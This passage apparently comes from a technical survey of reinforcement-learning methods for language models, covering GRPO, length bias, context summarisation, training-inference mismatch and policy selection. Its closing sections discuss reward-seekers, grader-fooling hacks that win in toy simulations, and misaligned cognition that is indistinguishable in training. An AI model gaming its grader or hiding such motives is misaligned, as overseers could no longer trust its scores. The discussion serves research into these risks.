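Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, kept GRPO but set all negative advantages to zero. The average score of Qwen2.5-0.5B on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 25.6% to 17.0%, below its score before training. The scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B fell by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. Their conclusion that negative feedback is essential therefore rests mostly on the smallest model.

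Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on successes more closely, using a small transformer that they trained from scratch to rewrite strings by known rules. The model had to reduce a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. Some problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model had to combine several rules into one valid step. Both methods used the same prompts, with four fresh samples for each prompt.

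Fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off, while GRPO continued to improve, especially on the hardest problems. The starting model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, and they found that fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO.

They explain the difference by comparing how often a step occurs in successes and failures. If a shortcut appears in k⁺ of n successful responses and k⁻ of G − n failed ones, GRPO's update for it has the sign of

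k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Fine-tuning only on successful attempts has no term that penalizes failures, so it trains the model to repeat an invalid reasoning step whenever the final answer is right. For a single small update, the expected direction is the same with or without the failure term, so the advantage of contrasting successes with failures must come from finite samples and repeated updates.

### A controlled comparison with one round of fine-tuning

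*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether fine-tuning could match GRPO given the same prompts and verifier. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and then report a count, sum or similar result. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and on a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

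For fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the base model once and kept the correct ones. GRPO sampled 19,200 responses from the changing policy over 300 steps. The easy and mixed comparisons used equal numbers of samples. Chaudhry searched 27 combinations of settings, including prompt sets, for fine-tuning but did no such search for GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy of three runs on 300 test problems. The base model scored 67.3%.

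| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on successes, three rounds | not tested | not tested | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Some responses reached the token limit and scored zero, and this happened more often with GRPO. If every such response were counted against GRPO, it would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

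Sampling from the improved model in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated prompts, or about 30%. The remaining gap combines the effects of failed samples, comparisons within groups, 300 refreshes instead of three, a higher learning rate and more samples.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where the base model scored 29.0% and GRPO with mixed prompts scored 58.0%. Fine-tuning on mixed prompts had few hard examples to learn from, because only 595 of its 7,961 correct responses were to hard problems. Limiting the number of responses per prompt might have narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and GRPO.

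Chaudhry points out that these results do not contradict Samineni and colleagues, who resample at every iteration. The results are evidence against treating all fine-tuning on verified successes as equivalent to GRPO. But GRPO did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0%, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

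Samineni and colleagues cite reports that random rewards can improve Qwen models as evidence that advantages are not essential. Chaudhry's study also included a single run with random rewards, which lowered accuracy to 47.7%.

Trainers can also use the two methods in sequence. *T²PO* (2026) describes fine-tuning an agent for one epoch on its own high-scoring trajectories before reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning reduced malformed actions, but too much of it weakened the model's reasoning and hindered the reinforcement learning that followed.

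### Which states the model learns from

Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the main difference is where the training states come from. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses states from a fixed data set, while reinforcement learning uses states that the current model reaches. For example, if an expert always opens the right file, histories in which the agent has opened the wrong one appear in the agent's own rollouts but not in the demonstrations.

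Nie tested this idea with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using GSM8K as the target task and TruthfulQA and MMLU to measure how much the model forgot. The supervised runs used either mild or deliberately aggressive settings. Nie also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student model wrote the beginning of an answer, a teacher model continued it, and the student learned the continuation.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
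|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive supervised fine-tuning | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student outperformed its damaged teacher on all three benchmarks. According to Nie, this happened because the teacher's advice was still useful in states the student had chosen. The student and teacher had moved almost equally far from the original model on Nie's measure of drift (0.01092 and 0.01093), so distance alone does not explain the forgetting.

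The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. Mild fine-tuning on fixed data improved GSM8K scores more and caused no more forgetting, so a good result did not require training on the model's own states. Nie also did not match the strength of the updates across methods and tested only one small model.

The method of Samineni and colleagues is reinforcement learning by Nie's criterion, because it trains on fresh samples from the current model. The term "supervised" describes the method's loss but not where its data comes from.

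### Why outputs grow longer

Samineni and colleagues also claim that the usual set-up encourages longer outputs, which developers then mistake for better reasoning. They attribute this to equal credit combined with GRPO's division by response length. For example, if two of eight attempts at a question pass, a failed answer with 200 tokens and one with 2,000 both have an advantage of −0.58.

| | Short failed answer | Long failed answer |
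|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 2,000 |
| Weight per token in GRPO | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |
| Weight per token after the correction, with L = 4,000 | −0.0000625 | −0.0000625 |

GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of an answer ten times as long receives a tenth of the penalty. On average, the policy changes as if the short failure were penalised ten times as heavily as the long one, so a model that is likely to fail learns to give longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

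Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces the response length with a constant L, such as the maximum number of tokens, and removes the division by the standard deviation. Apart from clipping, the objective becomes

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₜ wᵢₜ (rᵢ − mean of the scores).

The failures' advantage is now 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which gives the last row of the table. These numbers are small, but the learning rate can compensate. Every token in a response still gets equal credit, but on average the update follows the gradient of the expected score, so longer answers become more common only if they score better. The bias therefore comes from the division, and equal credit alone does not cause it.

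Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with the corrected version. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. The correction prevented this and made incorrect responses much shorter, while accuracy was similar. They also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

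In the Countdown experiments of Samineni and colleagues, incorrect responses became much longer under both methods that trained on failures, while correct ones grew only slightly. Fine-tuning on successes alone kept lengths roughly constant. This pattern is consistent with the bias, but the comparison varied whether training used failures, not whether it divided by length.

The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. Chaudhry's version of GRPO gave every token the same weight regardless of response length, and outputs still grew. With mixed prompts, the share of test responses that reached the token limit rose from 4.3% to 8.7%, so division by response length cannot be the only reason outputs grow.

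## Where real training departs from the formal state and policy

The history MDP assumes that the policy reads the complete history, which becomes harder as outputs get longer. A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input, is finite, and long inputs take a lot of compute well before they fill it. Agent software therefore discards or condenses old text as an episode goes on. The policy is also less well defined in practice than π is in the formal MDP, because one program samples the trajectories, another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

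### The visible context

The visible context is the part or summary of the history that the model receives at a given step,

cₜ = φ(hₜ),

where φ is the rule that the agent software applies. *ECHO* (2026) describes such a rule as a context manager, which has to keep cₜ below a maximum length at every step. The policy now has the form π(a | φ(h)), so the model must behave identically after any two histories with the same visible context.

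In the bug example, suppose the software drops the search reply before the model patches. The replies "A" and "B" then lead to the same context. If the model patches file A with probability p, it succeeds with probability

0.5 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 0.5 × [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)] = 0.5.

Success falls from 0.9 to 0.5 whatever the model does, although the search tool is as reliable as before. Searching no longer has any advantage over patching immediately, so the model can't learn to search from training.

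The history MDP remains exact, because φ only restricts which policies are available. The policy gradient still holds if the training code computes each ∇ log π from the context the model actually received. But the visible contexts do not generally form an MDP, because the distribution of the hidden state given a context can depend on the policy.

Suppose the context contains only the latest search reply and the number of searches so far, and it shows that the second search returned "B". If the model always searches twice, the first reply could have been either "A" or "B", and the bug is in file B with probability 0.9. If the model searches again only after the reply "A", the first reply must have been "A", so the two replies cancel out and the probability is 0.5. A patch to file B therefore has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, even though the visible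 context is the same. With complete histories, the belief about the bug's location does not depend on the policy.

### What agents forget

The simplest rule is a fixed window. Ma and colleagues define the policy over the whole history, but add that the agent can access only a bounded window of it. *KLong* (2026), on agents for extremely long tasks, splits example trajectories into overlapping pieces for supervised fine-tuning. Each piece starts with the task description and the material the agent read at the beginning, followed by a shortened version of the later history.

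Some omissions from the model's context are harmless. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model writes a search query in one call and answers the question in a second. The second call contains the question and the retrieved passages but not the query, which is normally irrelevant once the model has the passages.

The software can also add text from outside the history. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with limited interaction history as severely partially observable. Its method inserts advice that another model, or the agent itself, has drawn from earlier episodes. The collection changes during training, so the same history can produce different visible contexts at different times.

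A second kind of rule removes earlier reasoning. In *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025), the agent reasons before each action, but the stored trajectory keeps only the actions and observations, so the next round of reasoning starts from those actions and observations.

Removing reasoning from the history discards the results of the model's own computation, but no information about the environment. If the model used 2,000 tokens to work out how two functions interact, it may have to do so again at the next turn.

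Deleting reasoning can also erase a plan. Suppose a model hosts a guessing game and chooses a secret word in its reasoning, which the software then deletes. The model can still answer as if it had a word, by considering only words that fit its earlier answers, but this is harder than reading the word from its context.

The third common rule replaces old text with a summary. *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* compresses early segments when a trajectory approaches the length limit. *AgentBrew* (2026), whose tool-use trajectories often exceed 100,000 tokens, keeps the most recent steps in full and summarizes each earlier step in up to 500 words. The summaries include exact file paths, web addresses and identifiers, which the agent could not easily reconstruct. The context still grows with every step, but more slowly.

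According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the model summarises its own tool results once the context passes 80,000 tokens, a threshold its developers chose after comparing several. They combine this with a rule that discards some or all of the history and continues or restarts from what is left.

### Why forgetting breaks perfect recall

When the software drops the search reply, the model's input is the same whether the reply was "A" or "B", so the input no longer identifies which reply the model received. The model then lacks perfect recall, which Kuhn's theorem requires.

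If only reasoning is missing, the input still determines every earlier tool call and reply, so an ideal policy could behave the same way towards the environment as before, as in the guessing game. If actions or replies are missing, no amount of computation can in general make up for the loss, as with the function that had to be renamed in two files.

### Summaries as actions

When the model writes its own summaries, we can treat each summary as an action. The summary is a kind of thought, but it determines what later actions can depend on.

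Suppose the model in the bug example has searched, and the software then replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary mentions the search reply with probability w, and the model follows the reply if it can. The expected return is

0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w.

At w = 0.5 the return is 0.7, so a summary that includes the reply has an advantage of +0.2 and one that omits it has an advantage of −0.2. Training on the final test result can therefore teach the model what to include in a summary, without scoring summaries separately. If a different, fixed model writes the summaries, they belong to the environment and the training code should mask them.

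The model does not read the text before and after a summary as one continuous sequence, so *ReSum* (2025) cuts a trajectory with K summaries into K + 1 segments. Each segment is a training example with its own visible context, and all of them share the trajectory's advantage.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) trains coding agents in this way. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the software prompts the model to summarize the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The episode then continues from the summary and the last two turns. The final task reward applies to both the summaries and the ordinary actions.

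ReSum's loss averages over segments, so a trajectory with three summaries counts four times as much as one with none. Li, Hou and colleagues average over tokens instead. They also use PPO with a critic and one rollout per task, because methods that compare a group of rollouts have to wait for the slowest, and differences in the number of summaries make running times more uneven.

The critic-based advantages also need adjusting, because credit shrinks by a factor of γλ per token. If every segment has the final reward at its end, early segments appear closer to the outcome than they were. Li, Hou and colleagues therefore multiply each segment's advantages by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trained tokens in later segments. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9999, a segment followed by 20,000 trained tokens keeps about 14% of its advantage. They call this an approximation, because an exact calculation would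 require passing value estimates from later segments to earlier ones.

Two models were tested on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Both the original and the trained models could summarise their context up to three times per episode. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | After training |
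|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 26.2 |

These gains reflect both better summaries and ordinary improvement at the tasks. In a separate test, Li, Hou and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The untrained GLM-4.7-Flash solved 55.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. A better summariser made nearly as much difference as all the reinforcement learning, even though episodes contained only about one summary on average. The method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

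Summaries also change how agents behave. *ECHO* reports that summaries allow longer rollouts in search tasks, but that agents then take many more turns and write longer responses, which slows training.

### The Markovian Thinker

Most of these methods shorten the context only when they have to. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, a method that limits the context from the start, even for reasoning without tools.

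1. The model receives a question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The software deletes everything except the question, about the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software deletes again.
4. The episode ends when the model finishes or has used five chunks, for a total of up to 24,000 tokens.

The model has to learn to leave whatever it needs in the last 4,000 tokens, without being asked to write a summary. Training uses GRPO's advantages, and every chunk shares the reward for the final answer.

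Aghajohari and colleagues present this as a change to the environment's transition rule. At most steps the next state is the old state plus a token, but at the end of a chunk the transition also deletes text. Without tools, the visible context is almost an exact Markov state, because the next context depends only on the current one and the next token. It lacks only a count of how many of the five chunks the model has used.

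The main benefit is less computation. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all earlier tokens in its context, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the context's length. The table gives the number of these pairs, leaving out the question.

| Total reasoning | Full history | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 288 million pairs | 160 million pairs |
| 96,000 tokens | 4,608 million pairs | 736 million pairs |

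Quadrupling the reasoning length multiplies the number of pairs by 16 with the full history and by 4.6 with Delethink. Attention is only part of the computation, and Delethink processes the retained tokens twice, so it can require more total computation than the full history when the reasoning is shorter than about 32,000 tokens. For an average reasoning length of 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor would take 27 months with the full history and 7 months with Delethink.

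The researchers trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. With the same 24,000-token limit, Delethink scored higher than training with the full history on three mathematics benchmarks, and matched or slightly exceeded it on science questions and programming. The difference was larger with more reasoning at test time. The model trained on full histories stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model continued to improve up to 128,000 tokens.

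Delethink probably works because models already reason in roughly this way. Before further training, the small model did about as well with Delethink as with its full history. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also kept most of their accuracy with 16,000-token chunks.

Aghajohari and colleagues gave these larger models crossword puzzles to find a case where forgetting hurts, since solving a crossword requires keeping track of the words already found. The models performed about as well as they did with the full history on seven-by-seven grids, but worse on fourteen-by-fourteen grids.

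This problem is more serious for agents with tools. A model can rederive a forgotten equation from the question, but to recover the contents of a forgotten web page it would have to repeat the search, and the page might have changed. Aghajohari and colleagues say that their approach could not work for tasks such as retrieving information from a long text.

### Several distributions behind one symbol

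Their training also had to correct for a difference between the software that generated the reasoning and the software that trained the model on it. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes three distributions that can all be written as π.

| Distribution | Software | Weights | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | Inference engine, built for fast generation | Those in place when it sampled the token | Produces the trajectory |
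| π_old | Training engine | The same as for μ | Serves as the reference for measuring policy change |
| π | Training engine | The latest | Receives the update |

μ and π_old differ even when the weights and the input are the same. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and the two engines add in different orders. They may also store numbers with different precision.

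The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. A tiny numerical difference can switch a token to another expert, and so can an update to the weights. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the experts a 48-layer Qwen model used for the same response were different after a single update.

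π_old differs from π because its weights are stale. Trainers often split a large batch of samples into several parts and update the weights after each, so the later parts come from a policy that is outdated by the time they are used. Asynchronous systems also keep sampling during updates. A long rollout can then start with one version of the weights and finish with another, so no single policy produced it.

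The log-probability gap for each token is exactly the sum of these two effects,

log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ).

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured both terms in small Qwen3 models in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. When the sampler used 8-bit numbers, the numerical term stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training, or a 2% difference in probability. With 16-bit numbers, it was below 0.001. The lag term grew by two orders of magnitude when the sampler kept its original weights for 40 updates.

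### When the record contains different actions

Mismatch can also arise because the trainer receives different tokens from the ones the model sampled. Several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, a model might write "search" as two tokens, "sea" and "rch", although the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, would use one. If the software stores the text and converts it back to tokens later, the trainer receives one action where the model took two.

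Suppose the model wrote the two-token version, which had probability 0.03, when the single token had probability 0.6. The update would then adjust the single token, an action that was 20 times as likely but that the model never took. Every later token would also have a slightly different history, so two conversations with identical text can be different states in the token-level MDP. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend passing the token IDs directly to the trainer, which prevents the problem.

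The recorded probabilities can be wrong too. Some samplers exclude unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, rescaling raises each one's probability by about 11%, so the software has to record the rescaled values.

### The exact correction and its spread

Importance sampling corrects for samples from the wrong distribution by weighting them. The weight of a trajectory is

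w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | cₜ) / μ(aₜ | cₜ),

where the product runs over the tokens the model wrote, since the factors for the prompt and tool replies cancel. The policy gradient becomes

∇J = E_μ[w(τ) · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)].

This is exact for a rollout that spans several updates if each denominator uses the weights that sampled that token. The sampler must also be able to produce every trajectory that π can, which it cannot if it excludes some tokens that π allows.

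The difficulty is that the product can become very large or very small over a long trajectory. If every token is 1% more likely under π than under μ, the weight of a 1,000-token trajectory is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

Real differences partly cancel, so the table compares this worst case with independent random differences of about 1%. The effective sample size is the share of the batch that would be as informative without weights as the full batch is with them, assuming log w is normally distributed.

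| Tokens | All differences in one direction | Typical factor with random differences | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 10⁴³² | 24 | 0.005% |

Even random differences make the exact correction useless for very long trajectories, because a few trajectories dominate the average. Actual errors lie between the two cases. With the 8-bit sampler, Li, Zhou and Lan measured a total difference of 8.9 in log-probability on long responses, or a factor of about 7,300 in probability.

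### Token ratios and GSPO

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio, wₜ. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of correction accounts for changes in the probability of the next token after a given text, but not in the probability of reaching that text. In the bug example, it would correct for a change in how often the model patches file A after a search, but not for a change in how often it searches.

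Zheng, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that token ratios are a misuse of importance sampling. A ratio corrects an average over many samples, they point out, but training has only one sample from each next-token distribution. They also object that the reward belongs to the whole response while the correction applies to single tokens. Their alternative, GSPO, uses one ratio per response,

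s = [π(y) / π_old(y)]^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO gives every token in the response the same weight, and clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

The exponent 1/|y| keeps GSPO's ratio s close to 1, but s is then not the exact correction. If all 1,000 tokens of a response have a ratio of 1.01, the exact weight is about 21,000, while s is only 1.01. A ratio of 1.01 is harmless for a single token, but an average of 1.01 over 1,000 tokens means that the policy has changed a great deal. GSPO compensates with a very narrow clipping range. Zheng, Liu and colleagues let s vary from 0.9997 to 1.0004, whereas their version of GRPO allows token ratios from 0.8 to 1.27. At the upper limit for s, the exact weight of a 1,000-token response is about 1.5.

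In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO also needed Routing Replay, which records the experts used under the old weights and reuses them during the update. GSPO didn't need it, probably because averaging over a response smooths out the jumps in single-token probabilities.

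The sequence ratio may contribute little to this result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible if the clipping range is as narrow as GSPO's, because most of the weights that aren't clipped are then almost exactly 1.

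### When token ratios are a valid approximation

A few months later, the Qwen team offered a more favourable view of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as 1 + δₜ. The exact weight is then

∏ₜ (1 + δₜ) = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + products of two or more δs.

If the products are negligible, maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising a sum with one ratio per token, which is REINFORCE with token-level weights. This token-level sum is therefore a first-order approximation to the exact objective.

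Approximating the product of token ratios wₜ as one plus the sum of δₜ = wₜ − 1 can be inaccurate even when every δₜ is small. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the exact product is 1.0201 and the approximation gives 1.02. For 1,000 such tokens, the exact product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. The approximation is less accurate for the gradient than for the objective. The exact gradient weights token t by the whole product, while the approximate gradient weights it by wₜ alone, so the error in that weight is, to first order, proportional to the sum of the other tokens' δs.

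Zheng, Lin and colleagues conclude that training needs both fresh samples and a small numerical discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer. They tested this on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. To make the discrepancy large, they used 8-bit numbers in the sampler and 16-bit numbers in the trainer.

With one update per batch, the sampler and trainer had the same weights, and token-level correction gave the best and most stable results. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered scores. With two or more updates per batch, training also needed clipping and Routing Replay to remain stable.

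A drawback of Routing Replay is that it trains the model with experts it might not otherwise select. One version reuses the training engine's selections, and another reuses the inference engine's. The first worked better with two updates per batch, and the second with four or eight. With only one update, replaying the inference engine's selections reduced the discrepancy between the engines but gave no improvement.

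### Rounding errors and old weights need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan compared corrections for the two sources of mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on the number puzzle Countdown, using a sampler that was 8-bit, kept its original weights throughout, or both. They tested token ratios, capped at 2, and score centering.

The average of ∇ log π is zero for samples from the policy π but not for samples from the sampler μ. This creates a bias in which a positive advantage pulls the policy towards the sampler and a negative one pushes it away. Score centering addresses this bias by subtracting the average under μ from each token's gradient.

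The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent. The model started at 8.2%, and training without mismatch brought it to 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Old weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Token ratios | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Token ratios and centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centering fully repaired the damage from rounding, but no correction fully repaired the damage from the sampler's old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to feedback. The rounding error stays about the same size, but the lag comes from the trainer's own updates. A biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. Their test was severe because the sampler received no new weights during the run.

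Token ratios also eventually stop working. At step 11 with Qwen3-1.7B, their effective sample size fell below one half and the trained policy began to diverge from ordinary training. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose copying the new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. This prevented the collapses that still occurred with clipping alone. On the smaller model, their complete method was no more accurate than token ratios with centering, at 31.7% with old weights and 30.3% with both sources of mismatch.

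Even a perfect gradient correction leaves what *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the deployment gap. The update improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but users receive text from an inference engine, for which the same weights may not be optimal. Only making the two engines agree solves this completely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) does this with low-level routines that perform the calculations the same way in both engines. For Qwen3-8B, the two engines' probabilities became identical to the last bit, and training on GSM8K was faster and reached higher rewards than with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Such routines make μ equal to π_old, but π still moves away from both with every update until the sampler receives the new weights.

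## What the model does not say about the policy that training produces

When a language model reads its full history and the sampler and the trainer agree exactly, the history MDP ranks all policies by expected return, but it does not determine which one a training run will reach. Many policies have the same return, and a run can end at one that is far from the best.

### Policies with the same score

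A policy's expected return depends only on what it does in histories that it can reach. In the bug example, the search tool always returns "A" or "B". A policy that searches and patches the named file has a return of 0.9, whatever it would do after an error message, because no error message occurs. The policy gradient also has no term for histories that contain an error message. The network still assigns a probability to each action in those histories, but these probabilities come from earlier training and from updates on other histories.

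Two policies also earn the same reward in training when they follow different rules that lead to the same actions throughout. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both rules earn the same reward as long as the coin stays at that end.

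*Physics of RL*, a post about which habits of reasoning such training favours, describes a more consequential pair of policies. One is a look-up table that stores a good action for every training task and has no concept of reward. The other is a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. Both can get the maximum score in training. On a new task, the look-up table has no stored action, while the reward-seeker tries to work out what the grader will reward. Most useful policies are probably neither, since a model can learn general debugging skills without memorising fixes or reasoning about its grader.

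### How learning chooses between equal policies

The research group Geodesic analyses ties with a policy that has one adjustable number θᵢ for each action and chooses actions with probabilities πᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ). If action i earns reward rᵢ and the average reward is J, gradient ascent changes θᵢ in proportion to

πᵢ · (rᵢ − J).

Two actions with the same reward r have the same advantage, r − J, but the more common one gets the larger update. If their probabilities are π₁ and π₂, log(π₁/π₂) therefore changes in proportion to (π₁ − π₂)(r − J). When action 1 starts out more common and the policy still sometimes chooses something worse, this product is positive and the ratio π₁/π₂ keeps growing.

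Suppose a model solves a task by one method 20% of the time, by an equally good method 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Under this rule, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, the model uses the first method about 92.5% of the time and the second about 6.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1.

The MDP does not imply this outcome. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, which would leave the ratio at 2 to 1. So two training methods can start from the same model, use the same decision process and reach nearly the same score, but produce different policies.

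Chance also affects the resulting policy, because real updates use a limited number of samples. Geodesic simulated runs in which the two best actions were equally likely at the start. Individual runs drifted towards one or the other, and spread out more with small batches and high learning rates. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, criticises summarising such runs by their best or average performance. If half of the runs always use one method and half always use the other, the average describes a mixed policy that no run produced. The paper also mentions the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after an early bad outcome. Similarly, a coding agent whose first few searches mislead it may search less, and then collect too little evidence to correct the mistake.

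A common action can even beat a better one for a while. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while a hack that fools the grader always earns 1. Suppose the model starts with honest attempts 20% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and scores 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.17, and the first updates are proportional to

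- 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.17) = 0.126 for honest attempts;
- 0.01 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.0083 for hacks.

The update for honest attempts is about 15 times larger, so the policy learns to make them first. With exact gradients and enough training, it eventually switches to the hack. The optimal policy is therefore where the policy ends up after unlimited training. Where a real run stops depends on the starting probabilities and the length of the run. Geodesic cautions that these are toy models, and that the exact dynamics depend on giving each action its own θ.

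There is some evidence that starting frequencies help to predict real runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers the change in a behaviour between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. It predicts this change from the behaviour's initial frequency π and its selective advantage g, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage. Applying this rule to the behaviour and its alternatives gives a change in log-odds proportional to

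g · π(1 − π).

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one with the same g that occurs in half of them. The report compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs. Predictions based on both g and the initial frequency were more accurate than those based on the frequency alone.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under assumptions about learning rates and response lengths, GRPO and two of its variants are very likely to put almost all of the model's probability for a prompt on a single strategy, which they define as a group of trajectories that updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. A fixed KL penalty does not always prevent this, because a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next outweighs it. They argue that the loss of alternatives eventually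 makes accuracy collapse. To prevent the collapse, they prompt the model with several solution methods for each question and balance how quickly the strategies improve, which raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points with Qwen models.

### The same actions with different motives

The reward usually does not depend on why a model acted as it did. Geodesic represents a model's motives as a mixture of three patterns of cognition. An ineffective pattern mostly fails the task. An aligned pattern mostly completes it, both in training and elsewhere. A misaligned pattern behaves exactly like the aligned one in training but usually fails the intended task in new situations.

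The aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward, so the rule for tied actions applies to them too. Geodesic started three runs with different proportions of the two patterns. The runs had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only the one that started with more aligned than misaligned cognition generalised well. Under these assumptions, an observer could not identify the runs from their training scores, however much data they had.

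The mixture is a simplification. It assumes that motives are separate, that training changes only their proportions, and that the misaligned pattern never shows in behavior during training. If misaligned cognition occasionally led to a worse action, it would receive slightly less reward, and its share could shrink even if it started out large.

### The Price equation

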